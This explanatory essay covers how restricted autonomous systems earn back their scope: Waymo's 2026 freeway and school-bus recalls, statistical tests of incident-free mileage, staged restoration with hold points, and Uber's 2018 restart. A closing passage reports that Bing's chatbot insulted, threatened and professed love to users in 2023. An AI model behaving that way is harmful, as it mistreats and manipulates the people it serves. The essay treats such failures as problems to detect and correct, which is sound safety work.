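Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It restricted freeway driving twice in spring 2026 and again that autumn. The table combines Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA with three news articles: Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

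| Date in 2026 | What happened | Stated condition for resuming or taking part | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving. | Waymo has put measures in place, including better awareness of closures | A brief mention of the measures |
| May 18–19 | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. | Waymo has identified and addressed the root causes | A short explanation of the fault |
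| June 16–29 | Waymo installed new software, began to resume freeway driving on June 25 and finished the installation by June 29. | None stated beyond May's | A list of the changes |
| July 29 | Public freeway rides began to return, starting in Phoenix. | Riders join a list and wait for Waymo's approval | Waymo's announcement |
| November 5–11 | Three cars entered a closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police on Interstate 280. The DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways. | The DMV has proof that the cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards | Descriptions of the incidents |
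| Later in November | Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market and recalled 4,488 vehicles. | Waymo is confident about how its cars will handle closed lanes | A count of incidents, with no final remedy by November 30 |

April's condition required Waymo to take certain measures but didn't require it to show that they worked. The restriction covered only Phoenix, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, although the federal report doesn't name a city. If it did cover only Phoenix, Waymo was treating the failure as local while its cars kept using freeways elsewhere. Better information about planned closures might also do little for a car that doesn't respond properly to the cones in front of it, which is how the cars failed in May.

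The condition set in May was better because it referred to root causes. Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. The first fault requires changing how the software weighs hazards, while the second requires better perception. The June software was meant to improve both, and to slow the car whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to avoid planned construction zones and let remote staff give more help to a car that entered one.

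The report doesn't break down the seven cars by fault or give test results for either repair. Waymo may well have had such results. Its Safety Board asked on June 1 for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones, and reviewed it a week later. The federal form has a field for how the new software differs from the old but none for how well the new version did in tests, so recall reports seldom contain proof that a repair works.

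Changing the car's priorities can also create the opposite fault. If the software ranks construction zones above other hazards, a car might stay out of a coned lane and hit debris it would once have swerved around. Evidence for the June repair should have included encounters with cones on one side and an obstacle ahead.

Waymo began resuming freeway driving four days before it finished updating its cars. This was harmless if only updated cars used the freeways, which should have been easy to arrange, but the report doesn't state whether Waymo did this. The month of freeway driving before public rides resumed was a sensible precaution. Data on how many closures the cars encountered that month, and how they responded, would have been better evidence than anything Waymo published.

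California's two approvals for Waymo to serve more of the state were not evidence that the June repair worked. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission cleared the expansion on August 14 in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), but they reviewed only the company's plan for passenger safety and left safe driving to the DMV. The DMV had approved the wider area on November 21, 2025, months before the Phoenix incidents.

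The autumn incidents tested the repair. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight between October 1 and November 6. On November 6 Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and on November 9 three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. Either those cars had the update and it failed within three days, or they didn't have it yet and Waymo was letting them use freeways although it knew about the problem. The second explanation is quite possible, because the June update took 13 days to reach every car.

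### What the freeway counts leave open

Waymo's reports list 13 incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, before the June repair, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, after it. These counts alone don't show whether the repair worked, because the cars may have driven a different distance on freeways in each period, and the recall reports don't give the mileage.

| Freeway miles in autumn, compared with spring | Change in incidents per mile |
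|---|---|
| Half as many | 69% higher |
| The same | 15% lower |
| Three times as many | 72% lower |

Even the mileage wouldn't settle the matter, since a car can enter a closed lane only where there is one. A better measure would be

entry rate = closures entered ÷ closures encountered

With this measure, routing cars away from roadworks wouldn't make Waymo's software look repaired. Such routing protects workers, but it fails when a closure is missing from the map. The raw counts are also hard to interpret because several cars often failed on the same day, perhaps at the same closure. The spring total is incomplete because Waymo based its May restriction on "these and other events" without listing the others.

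The cause of the autumn incidents is also unclear. Wilkins quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which doesn't explain why the June software didn't prevent it. That software may have worked only for certain layouts of cones, or a later release may have undone the repair. The hardware could also matter, because the June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the November recall covers the fifth and sixth. If most of the failures happened in sixth-generation cars, the June repair might have worked on the cars that received it. A new restoration request would need different tests for each explanation, so Waymo has to find out which is right before it can prove much.

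Waymo described the November episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and noted that nobody was hurt in the one on Highway 101. The DMV saw a recurring problem that Waymo's earlier corrections hadn't fixed. The DMV's view is more convincing, since the recall reports list 24 incidents in seven months and the cars often failed in groups. Even if the incidents are rare compared with the number of freeway trips, they could share a cause.

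In earlier disputes, Waymo has defended itself with its overall record. By its own count, it has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. That record is a good argument for letting Waymo continue on city streets. It is almost no help in judging the freeway repair, because none of the 11 autumn incidents involved a collision, so none affected the crash statistics. The record also combines all types of road, and the public had been riding on freeways for only part of the year.

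Waymo can still gather better evidence in California. The order restricts its permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so specialists can supervise cars on the freeways. The specialists could seek out roadworks, and the DMV could then ask how many closures the cars met, how many they entered and how often the specialists took over, with separate figures for each software release and hardware generation.

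### The school bus recall

In 2025 Waymo repaired a fault that made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses. Drivers must wait while a bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, because children may be crossing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the fault to the combination of an existing feature and a new software release. The feature was meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release, on August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on to clear the road.

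This is a much more specific explanation than Waymo gave for its freeway incidents, and engineers could test it. They could replay the same encounters with the old predictions, then with the new predictions but without the feature. If the explanation is right, the car should keep waiting in both cases. They would also need to check that the repaired car still makes way for an ambulance, because the repair gives less priority to getting out of other vehicles' way.

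Waymo later identified September 22 as the date of the first known case. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the number of times its cars passed school buses, found the fault and wrote a fix. On October 30 the company decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule, and it installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The recall report mentions "successful validation" before the release but doesn't describe the tests. It also doesn't mention restricting the cars in the meantime, although Waymo could presumably have kept them away from school bus routes for an hour or two each morning and afternoon.

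Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, from September 25 to November 14. The last came while the update was being installed, so the repair could still have worked if that car was running the old software. But Austin's school district kept recording violations after the update, and Futurism, which published Wilkins's article, also reported a school's claim that the patch wasn't working.

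Waymo and the district could both be right, because they were counting different things. Waymo's count of 12 includes only citations that it linked to one fault, so it leaves out events without a citation, including the first known case. A school district that monitors its buses can count every illegal pass, whatever the cause. If the cars had also sometimes passed buses illegally before the August release, repairing the new fault would only have restored the old rate. For example, the cars might have illegally passed one bus a week before the release, four a week with the fault and one a week after the repair. The district would then still see illegal passes even though Waymo had corrected the fault.

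The district's measure matters more for deciding what the cars may do, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever made the car move. A restoration criterion should therefore cover the whole failure, here driving past a stopped school bus, as well as the cause the company found. To tell whether a new violation shows that the repair failed, somebody has to match the district's record of it with the car's log.

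| What the car's log shows | What it means | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| The car didn't have the update | The installation was incomplete | Keep cars without it away from school buses |
| An updated car drove on to clear the way for the bus | The repair failed on this variant | Withdraw the claim that the repair works, and restrict the cars until a new one passes |
| An updated car didn't recognise the stop arm | The cars have a second fault | Repair and test it separately |
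| A remote worker wrongly told the car to proceed | The software may be sound, but the procedure isn't | Change the procedure or the training, and test that too |

Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps in judging how serious the fault was but not whether the repair worked, because even unrepaired cars could pass buses illegally less often than human drivers do.

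## How much trouble-free operation is enough

Waymo drove on freeways for about a month in summer 2026 before it let the public ride there again, but it didn't publish how far its cars went, which matters more than how long they drove. A fault that appears once in 100,000 miles on average could easily not appear in a 100,000-mile test, so an operator has to decide before the test how much trouble-free operation would be convincing.

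### The zero-failure bound

Suppose incidents happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. The number of incidents then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If the rate is λ incidents per mile and the cars drive m miles, then

chance of no incidents = e^(−λm)

chance of exactly k incidents = e^(−λm) × (λm)ᵏ ÷ k!

The operator wants to show that the rate is below some limit L. It therefore looks for a distance so long that a system exactly at the limit would complete it without an incident only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−Lm) = 0.05 gives Lm = −ln 0.05, which is about 3.0, so

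clean miles needed for 95% confidence = 3.0 ÷ L

If the limit is 1 incident per million miles, the cars have to drive 3.0 million miles without an incident. A test that allows one incident has to cover 4.7 million miles, and a test that allows two has to cover 6.3 million. A system exactly at the limit would pass each of these tests about 5% of the time.

If an event can happen only in certain situations, the operator can count those situations instead. For the operator to be 95% confident that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the lane closures it encounters, the car must encounter about 3,000 without entering any.

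### False passes and false failures

If a fault caused one incident per 100,000 miles before the repair, and the repair did nothing, the cars would still have a 37% chance of driving the next 100,000 miles without an incident. Over 300,000 miles, the chance of such a false pass falls to 5%. If the operator measured the original rate in an unlucky month, the true rate could be lower because of regression to the mean, which would make a false pass more likely.

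The longer test also fails some good repairs. If a repair cuts the incident rate tenfold, to one per million miles, the system still has a 26% chance of at least one incident in 300,000 miles. The operator can reduce these false failures by running an even longer test and allowing an incident or two.

| Incidents allowed | Length of test | Chance that unrepaired software passes | Chance that software ten times better fails |
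|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 miles | 5% | 26% |
| 1 | 474,000 miles | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 630,000 miles | 5% | 3% |

Allowing two incidents during the test is a good trade-off if they are mild, such as stopping too long at a junction, but it would be indefensible if they were deaths.

The operator has to choose the row before the test begins. If it starts with the first row and switches to the second only after an incident, faulty software gets a second chance to pass, and the false-pass rate rises from 5% to about 8%.

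The chance that a repair worked also depends on how often such repairs work, so a confidence of 95% doesn't mean a 95% chance that it worked. Suppose half of a company's repairs remove the fault and half do nothing. After a clean run of 300,000 miles, the chance that the fault remains is about 5%. If nine in ten of its repairs do nothing, the chance is 31% after the same run.

### When the count restarts

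Miles driven without an incident are evidence about the software version in use at the time. An update may change the incident rate, so the operator should normally restart the count after each one. This applies even if a company's software has become safer over three years, because several updates in that period may have made it less safe, and the latest one could too.

Some changes, such as a new payment screen for passengers, obviously don't matter. For others, the operator can replay recorded scenes through both versions. The operator can reasonably keep counting the old version's miles if both versions respond identically in every scene relevant to the fault, but a retrained model rarely will.

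Restarting the mileage count after every software update can make a test impossible to finish. A fleet that drives 100,000 freeway miles a week needs three weeks for a 300,000-mile test, so a company that updates its driving software every week will never complete one. It would have to freeze the software for three weeks except for urgent repairs, and even those might restart the count.

Restarting also gives faulty software more chances to pass. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false pass, software that still has the fault has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An operator should therefore report its failed attempts along with the successful one.

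### Testing again after a failure

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculated how much longer the next test should be after software fails one. Their example is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Its owner wanted 99% confidence that it would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies, which takes 4,602 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed during the test, engineers would repair it, and one proposal was to then restart the same test.

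That is less strict than it sounds, because it ignores the failure as well as the software's earlier successes. Software that fails early in a test may come from a careless team or be too complicated, and the next version may share those problems.

Littlewood and Wright compare two alternatives. The first keeps a running total of all emergencies and failures since testing began. The second replaces the limit on the failure rate with a prediction that the software has about a 99% chance of handling the next 46 emergencies.

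| Failures so far | Total emergencies required, limit on the rate | Total emergencies required, prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |

If the software fails in emergency number 1,000, the first rule requires 5,635 more emergencies without a failure, and the second, the prediction rule, requires 8,229. If it fails in the last emergency of the test, the first rule requires only 2,033 more, which makes the follow-up test easier than the original. The prediction rule still requires 4,627. Littlewood and Wright prefer the prediction rule because a failed test always leads to a harder one, and because it takes account of how bad the software might be. Being 99% sure that the failure rate is below a limit leaves a 1% chance that it is above, possibly far above.

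Neither rule gives credit for the repair, which is cautious. But both assume the repair didn't make the software worse, and Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that a bad repair could do unlimited damage. The engineers therefore still need to run the tests for side effects described in the previous section.

Under the first rule, if the limit is 1 incident per million miles and an incident occurs after 1 million miles, the cars need to drive another 3.7 million miles without an incident. If it occurs after 2.5 million, they need only 2.2 million more. An operator that finds the prediction rule too demanding could at least require the original 3.0 million in the second case, so that a late incident never shortens the test.

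### Deaths and other rare harms

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that its driverless cars do no worse, an operator needs 275 million miles without a death, according to a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A fleet driving 100,000 freeway miles a week would take 53 years to cover that distance, and a software update during that time could require the count to start again.

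A shorter record shows very little about the death rate. If nobody has died in 3 million miles, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1 death per million miles, which is about 90 times the human average.

An operator seeking restoration usually doesn't have to prove that much, because the request concerns a particular fault that occurs far more often than a death. But if the fault could kill someone, a test of reasonable length can show only that it has become rare enough not to appear during the test. The operator then needs other evidence that the fault is rare enough to justify restoration.

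### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before it goes on the road. Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with the road record, but it ordinarily requires them to assign a probability to every possible incident rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when the record contains no incidents, the invented details can determine the answer.

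In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference, a method that requires less. For a clean record, it works as follows.

1. The assessor states a goal for the incident rate, stricter than the limit, and how confident they are that the system meets it. They might be 90% confident, for example.
2. They consider every set of probabilities that fits this statement.
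3. They pick the one that gives the least support to the claim that the rate is below the limit. This puts the 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the limit. A system just above the limit is unacceptable, but it is hard to expose because it has so few incidents.
4. They update the probabilities with the clean miles. If L is the limit, g the goal and m the number of miles, then

odds after the test = odds before the test × e^(m × (L − g))

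5. They find the distance at which the odds reach 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence.

In their example, the limit is the death rate for human drivers and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts 90% confident needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident, while one who starts 10% confident needs 476 million. The standard figure of 275 million lies in between.

The same formula works for a repaired fault. Suppose the limit is 1 incident per million miles and the goal is 1 per 10 million.

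| Confidence before the test that the repair meets the goal | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows why the operator shouldn't choose the starting figure alone. A company that declares itself 95% confident doesn't have to drive at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting somewhat below the fraction of similar systems that turned out to be sound after passing similar checks. If a company's last ten repairs all passed simulation but only seven held on the road, it has no basis for starting at 90%.

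The conservative method requires much more evidence after a failure. Suppose one person has died and the company wants to claim fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles. A conventional Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method, starting from 90% confidence, requires 3.88 billion. The conservative method also can't support any claim stricter than the goal, no matter how long the system runs without a failure.

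The assessor has to repeat the third step for each new question, because the probabilities that give the most pessimistic answer about whether the rate is below a limit don't give the most pessimistic estimate of its average. Zhao and colleagues show that using the probabilities chosen for one question to answer the other makes the answer too optimistic.

### Reusing miles from another version or place

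Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to an updated car, or the same car in a new city. The assessor states how confident they are that the car is no less safe after the change. The table assumes that the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
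| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor has even a 1% doubt that the new version is as good as the old one, they need 19 million miles. If they are only 80% confident, they need far more than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch, because they started with 90% confidence that the old version met the goal. If the assessor has direct evidence about the new version, such as its own simulation results, they should use that too.

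After an incident, "no worse than before" is the wrong standard for the fault itself, since the old version had the fault. That standard is more useful for everything else the car does. For example, a company that has fixed how its cars handle lane closures might use the miles they drove before the fix to argue that they still merge safely, if it can show that the fix didn't affect merging.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the idea to a change from autumn and winter to spring and summer, with the same car, software and city. In their example, difficult scenes, such as those with rain or poor light, make up 14% of all scenes in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones. They treat this difference as grounds for 90% confidence that the warmer months are no more dangerous.

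In this example, 1,000 failure-free scenes from the colder months provide about as much evidence of safety in the warmer months as 120 failure-free scenes from the warmer months themselves. Each additional winter scene adds less, because no number of them can remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe. A company moving from summer to winter would have a much weaker case for reusing its earlier evidence. The study leaves software updates to future work, so it does not support applying this ratio to a repair.

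### Letting limited use justify more use

An operator may only need to show that a system will probably run for the next month without a mishap, rather than prove that it is safe for its whole life. The operator can then use that month's record to decide about the following months. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how much further use a clean record can justify.

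Their simplest version starts with the probability P that the system has no relevant fault at all. If it does have one, let s be the chance that it would still have got through the use so far without a mishap. The chance that it also gets through k times as much further use is then

(P + (1 − P) × s^(k+1)) ÷ (P + (1 − P) × s)

Nobody knows s, so the calculation uses the value that gives the lowest answer. This worst case is a fault of moderate frequency, because a frequent fault would probably have appeared already and a very rare one probably won't appear soon.

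| Confidence at the start that there is no fault | Further use that a clean record supports, with 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 50% | A fifth of the use so far |
| 72% | Half |
| 82% | The same amount again |
| 90% | Three times as much |
| 92% | Five times as much |

If ten cars have driven for a month without a mishap, that record supports another 30 car-months of driving with 90% confidence. The operator can run ten cars for three months or 30 cars for one. A growing fleet reaches the limit quickly. In one example, five vehicles run for two years, which supports five times as much further use. The same five vehicles would take ten years to reach that limit, but if the operator adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet reaches it in about ten months.

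Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, used similar reasoning to explain how regulators can approve a new aircraft. A type may eventually make 100 million flights or more, though it might make only 1,000 before approval. Those 1,000 flights can't support a prediction for the type's whole life, but they may support one for the first six months, when few of the aircraft are in service. Experience from those six months can then support a prediction for the next six. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers whether they found this account plausible.

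The method's main weakness is its assumption that the system may have no faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this plausible for a simple vehicle in a mine or a factory, but not for a car that relies on machine learning in city traffic. They would use the method for such a car only briefly, at the start of operation. The method is more promising after a repair, because engineers can sometimes be fairly sure they have removed a particular bug, even though the car surely has others.

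A single mishap invalidates the argument because it proves that the fault exists. The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. If an operator moves from quiet roads to busy ones, the amount of further driving that its record on quiet roads justified doesn't carry over.

### Deploying before the proof is complete

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that a developer may have to deploy before it can be confident that its cars are safe enough. Only large-scale use can supply the missing evidence, and a rule that requires the evidence first would keep the cars off the road forever. They would accept a reasonable expectation of safety at the start if the developer has

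- tested as much as is practicable
- followed sound engineering standards
- committed itself to monitoring every incident and near miss, and acting on them before people are hurt
- built a culture in which safety concerns are heard.

Suppose a company simulates 10 billion miles, records 100 million miles of road data to feed the simulation, and drives 10 million test miles. An event that happens once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the road data, so the simulation may never include it. One kind of event this rare hardly matters, but there may be many. If there are 1,000 kinds, about 370 will be missing from the data, and the cars will meet one of them about every 270,000 miles.

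Some uncertainty will almost certainly remain on the first day. It is difficult to decide who should bear it, because other road users haven't agreed to take part in the experiment. Koopman and Wagner partly answer this by saying that a developer may not use the promise of later updates to justify lower initial standards.

Their argument is weaker for a company that wants to return after an incident. Its earlier testing didn't prevent the incident, so its expectations deserve less trust than before. If it also withheld information, as Cruise did, its promise to report and act on near misses should count for little until someone else can check it. A company that found its own fault early and reported it promptly deserves much more trust.

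### Near misses and rule violations

Near misses and rule violations happen much more often than injuries, so an operator can measure them in far fewer miles. The connection is

injury rate = rate of near misses × share of near misses that cause an injury

Suppose that before a repair, a fleet's cars enter closed lanes 10 times per million miles, and 1 entry in 1,000 injures a road worker. That is one injury per 100 million miles. After the repair, the cars drive 3 million miles without entering a closed lane, so the operator can be 95% confident that the entry rate is below 1 per million miles. If 1 entry in 1,000 still causes an injury, the injury rate is below 1 per billion miles. Confirming that directly would take 3 billion miles without an injury.

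The saving holds only if the share of entries that injure someone stays the same. The repair may have stopped the slow entries, which rarely hurt anyone, and left a few fast ones. If 1 in 100 of the remaining entries injures someone, the injury rate could still be as high as before. The operator should therefore compare the speed and circumstances of the remaining near misses with those of the earlier ones.

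A good substitute for accidents has to lead to harm in the same way they do. Driving past a stopped school bus is a good one, because each violation puts children at risk of being hit. Harsh braking is a weaker one, since a car that never detects the bus won't brake for it.

Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver or the car itself ends automated driving. A nervous driver may take over needlessly, and an inattentive one may miss a danger that happens to cause no harm. As the software improves, drivers come to trust it more and watch it less. The number of disengagements can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to safety. A regulator that uses the number as a test also gives the company a reason to tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

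Disengagement figures are still useful for planning how much testing to do, and studying near misses is one of the best ways to find a fault before it hurts anyone. Koopman and Wagner want each measure tied to a specific claim in the developer's safety case, so that a bad result shows which part of the argument has failed. A sudden rise in near misses is a good reason to restrict a system again, but a fall is a good reason to restore it only if someone has established a link between near misses and harm.

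An overall failure rate can also hide frequent failures in the situation that matters. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a separate failure probability for each kind of situation, which engineers update as evidence comes in. A million miles without a failure in daylight would then barely change the estimate for rainy nights. Similarly, an agent's record of reading data shouldn't be grounds for letting it delete data.

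### Dependent events and incomplete monitoring

The Poisson calculation assumes that incidents are independent, but incidents with a common cause often come in groups, as Waymo's entries into construction zones did. Grouping makes a clean run weaker evidence of a low incident rate. Suppose a fleet averages one incident per million miles, but the incidents arrive in groups of four. The groups are then 4 million miles apart on average, and the fleet has a 47% chance of driving 3.0 million miles without an incident, instead of the 5% chance it would have if incidents were independent. The operator would need 12 million clean miles for the original level of confidence. It can partly avoid this by counting separate closures or storms instead of cars.

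Salako and Zhao (2024), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a very long record without failures can lower an assessor's confidence. In one of their examples, an assessor starts out 75% confident that a safety system meets its goal but has some doubt about whether the tests are independent. Confidence rises as the tests succeed, then falls, because the assessor eventually has to suspect that the tests are too easy or too similar, or that nobody is detecting the failures.

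This result shows that more of the same testing can't remove every doubt, though it is a worst case and doesn't mean that success is normally bad news. After 100,000 trouble-free miles on the same ten roads, an operator will probably learn more from new roads than from another 100,000 miles on the old ones.

Missed incidents weaken the numbers in a simpler way. If monitoring detects only a fraction d of the incidents, then

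clean miles needed for 95% confidence = 3.0 ÷ (L × d)

A company that detects half of its incidents therefore needs 6.0 million miles without a recorded incident instead of 3.0 million. It can estimate d, the fraction of incidents it detects, by planting known cases, as when checking an agent's reviewers. If it has no idea what d is, it can't conclude anything from the mileage alone.

A busy chatbot can more easily make up for poor detection. To show that a fault affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions, an operator who notices every case needs 30,000 clean sessions. If only one affected user in twenty complains, the operator needs 600,000 sessions without a complaint. A service with 10 million sessions a day reaches that number in about an hour and a half, although it should spread the test over a week to include different users. If users never complain about the fault, people have to check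 a sample of answers instead.

The records also need to distinguish between kinds of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene when a car's planned move looks unsafe. The monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Recording which of the two occurred makes no difference to the assessment until the monitor makes a mistake. In one of their examples, after a single mistake, an assessor who knows which kind it was must see about a thousand times as many further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence as an assessor who knows only that the monitor made a mistake.

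The second assessor is more easily reassured despite having no more information. Under weaker assumptions about how rare each kind of mistake could be, no amount of trouble-free operation restores the first assessor's confidence. An operator that records every failure under one heading may therefore restore a system far too early, even with a cautious formula.

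## Restoring scope in steps and deciding who approves it

Even a good test record supports only a limited amount of further use, so an operator should restore scope in steps. Someone has to approve each step, and the people who know the most about a repair usually have the most to gain from restoring scope quickly.

### A procedure with hold points

Suppose a robotaxi company stopped driverless freeway trips because its cars had entered closed lanes. It has since repaired the software, which now passes the company's simulations. The table shows one way the company could restore freeway trips in steps. Each row ends in a hold point, where expansion stops until named people have reviewed specified evidence and approved the next step.

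| Step | What the cars may do | Minimum exposure | Permission lapses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised operation | 100 cars use the freeways of one city, day and night, with a specialist behind the wheel | 3,000 lane closures | 60 days |
| 2. A small share, under easy conditions | 10 empty cars drive there without a specialist, in dry daylight | 300 closures | 30 days |
| 3. More cars | 100 empty cars, in dry daylight | 3,000 closures | 60 days |
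| 4. Night | The same cars also drive on dry nights | 3,000 closures at night | 60 days |
| 5. Passengers | The same cars carry the public | 3,000 closures | 90 days |

The company would then restore driving in rain and in other cities in the same way. If each car meets two closures a day, each of the first three steps takes at least 15 days. Many of those encounters will involve the same roadworks, so the company should also require a minimum number of different closures.

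The same stop rule applies at every step. If a car enters a closed lane, or would have done so without human help, every car returns to step 1 until engineers know why. A milder signal, such as twice as much hard braking as in step 1, only keeps the cars at the current step.

When the specialist leaves, the company scales back almost every other part of the deployment. Three hundred closures without an entry show only that the cars enter fewer than about 1 in 100, so step 2 can't prove that the repair is good enough. But it can reveal a major problem that specialists had been masking, while exposing only ten empty cars to it.

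From then on, each step widens only one dimension. If the company added night driving and passengers at the same time and the cars began to stop in odd places, it couldn't easily tell whether darkness or passengers' requests were causing it.

The lapse date is meant to stop a trial from continuing just because nobody has reviewed it. If nobody renews the permission by then, the cars finish their trips and return to the previous step.

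The same procedure works for a chatbot that recommended an adult dose for a child. At first, a pharmacist could approve every answer about doses. The chatbot could then answer 1% of questions about adult doses of common painkillers without review, then all of them, and only later questions about children's doses. That last step needs its own evidence, because the original error involved a child's dose.

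### Why widening needs a stricter threshold

If an operator uses the same incident rate as the threshold for both widening and cutting scope, a system with a rate close to that threshold will keep gaining and losing scope by chance. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a month and has a mild fault, such as stopping too long at junctions, 5 times a month on average. The operator permits night service after any month with 5 incidents or fewer and withdraws it after any month with more. If the incidents are independent, 38% of months will have more than 5, and the permission will change about every two months even though the software stays the same.

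A gap between the thresholds for restoring and withdrawing service would fix this. For example, the operator could restore night service only after a month with 2 or fewer incidents, and withdraw it only after a month with 9 or more.

| True incidents per million miles | Chance that a month permits widening | Chance that a month triggers a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | Under 0.1% |
| 5 | 12% | 7% |
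| 12 | 0.05% | 85% |

A fleet with a true rate of 5 now changes status about once every 11 months. The thresholds still let good software regain its scope quickly and remove scope quickly from bad software. But a system whose rate is between the thresholds mostly keeps its current status, so two identical fleets can have different permissions for a while.

The operator should first set the threshold for cutting scope at the highest incident rate it can tolerate, then set the threshold for widening scope below it. If it set the widening threshold first and put the cutting threshold above it, the gap would become an excuse for tolerating more incidents. A single serious injury should also be able to trigger a cut, whatever the monthly count.

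Another reason for the stricter threshold is that the operator has a record of how the system performs in its current scope, while the wider scope involves conditions the system hasn't recently faced. The operator needs some margin for what it may find there.

### Uber's return to public roads

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 40 mph, and its only operator was not watching the road. Uber stopped its self-driving tests in every city.

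Uber resumed its self-driving tests in Pittsburgh on December 20, 2018, with the approval of Pennsylvania's transport department. The cars drove a loop of about a mile between two company offices, at no more than 25 mph, and not at night or in wet weather. Before the crash they had driven at up to 55 mph, by day and night. Two employees now sat in the front, which restored a safeguard Uber had dropped the autumn before the crash, when it went from two operators to one.

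The restart reduced the danger in several ways. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking from 25 mph takes about 40% of the distance it takes from 40 mph. A second employee could notice if the first looked away, and daylight made pedestrians easier for both to see.

But the loop could provide little evidence about the failure in Tempe, which involved a pedestrian in the dark on a faster road. A car averaging 15 mph for eight hours would complete 120 laps a day, mostly past the same buildings and junctions. The loop was a good first step but would have been a poor basis for a return to 55 mph at night. Driving at that speed in the dark needed separate tests, such as a dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course after dark.

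California's DMV gave Uber a new testing permit in February 2020, almost two years after the crash. That December, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, so Uber's return to testing never led to a driverless public service.

### Bing's turn limits

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot on February 7, 2023. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which it insulted them, threatened them or declared its love. Microsoft traced much of this to conversations of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model or lead it to adopt the user's tone. On February 17 it limited the number of turns, a turn being one question and its reply.

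| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| Early March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| Early June | 30 | 300 |

The limit addressed the suspected cause, and Microsoft could enforce it without exception because software can count turns. It also had little effect on most users, since by Microsoft's figures the vast majority found their answers within five turns.

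Small steps suit this kind of fault particularly well. While the limit is five turns, the company can't learn from ordinary use how the chatbot would behave on the sixth. Raising the limit to six lets engineers compare the fifth and sixth replies across many conversations, and stop raising it if the replies are getting stranger. Four days can be long enough for a popular chatbot, though it would be far too short for a car.

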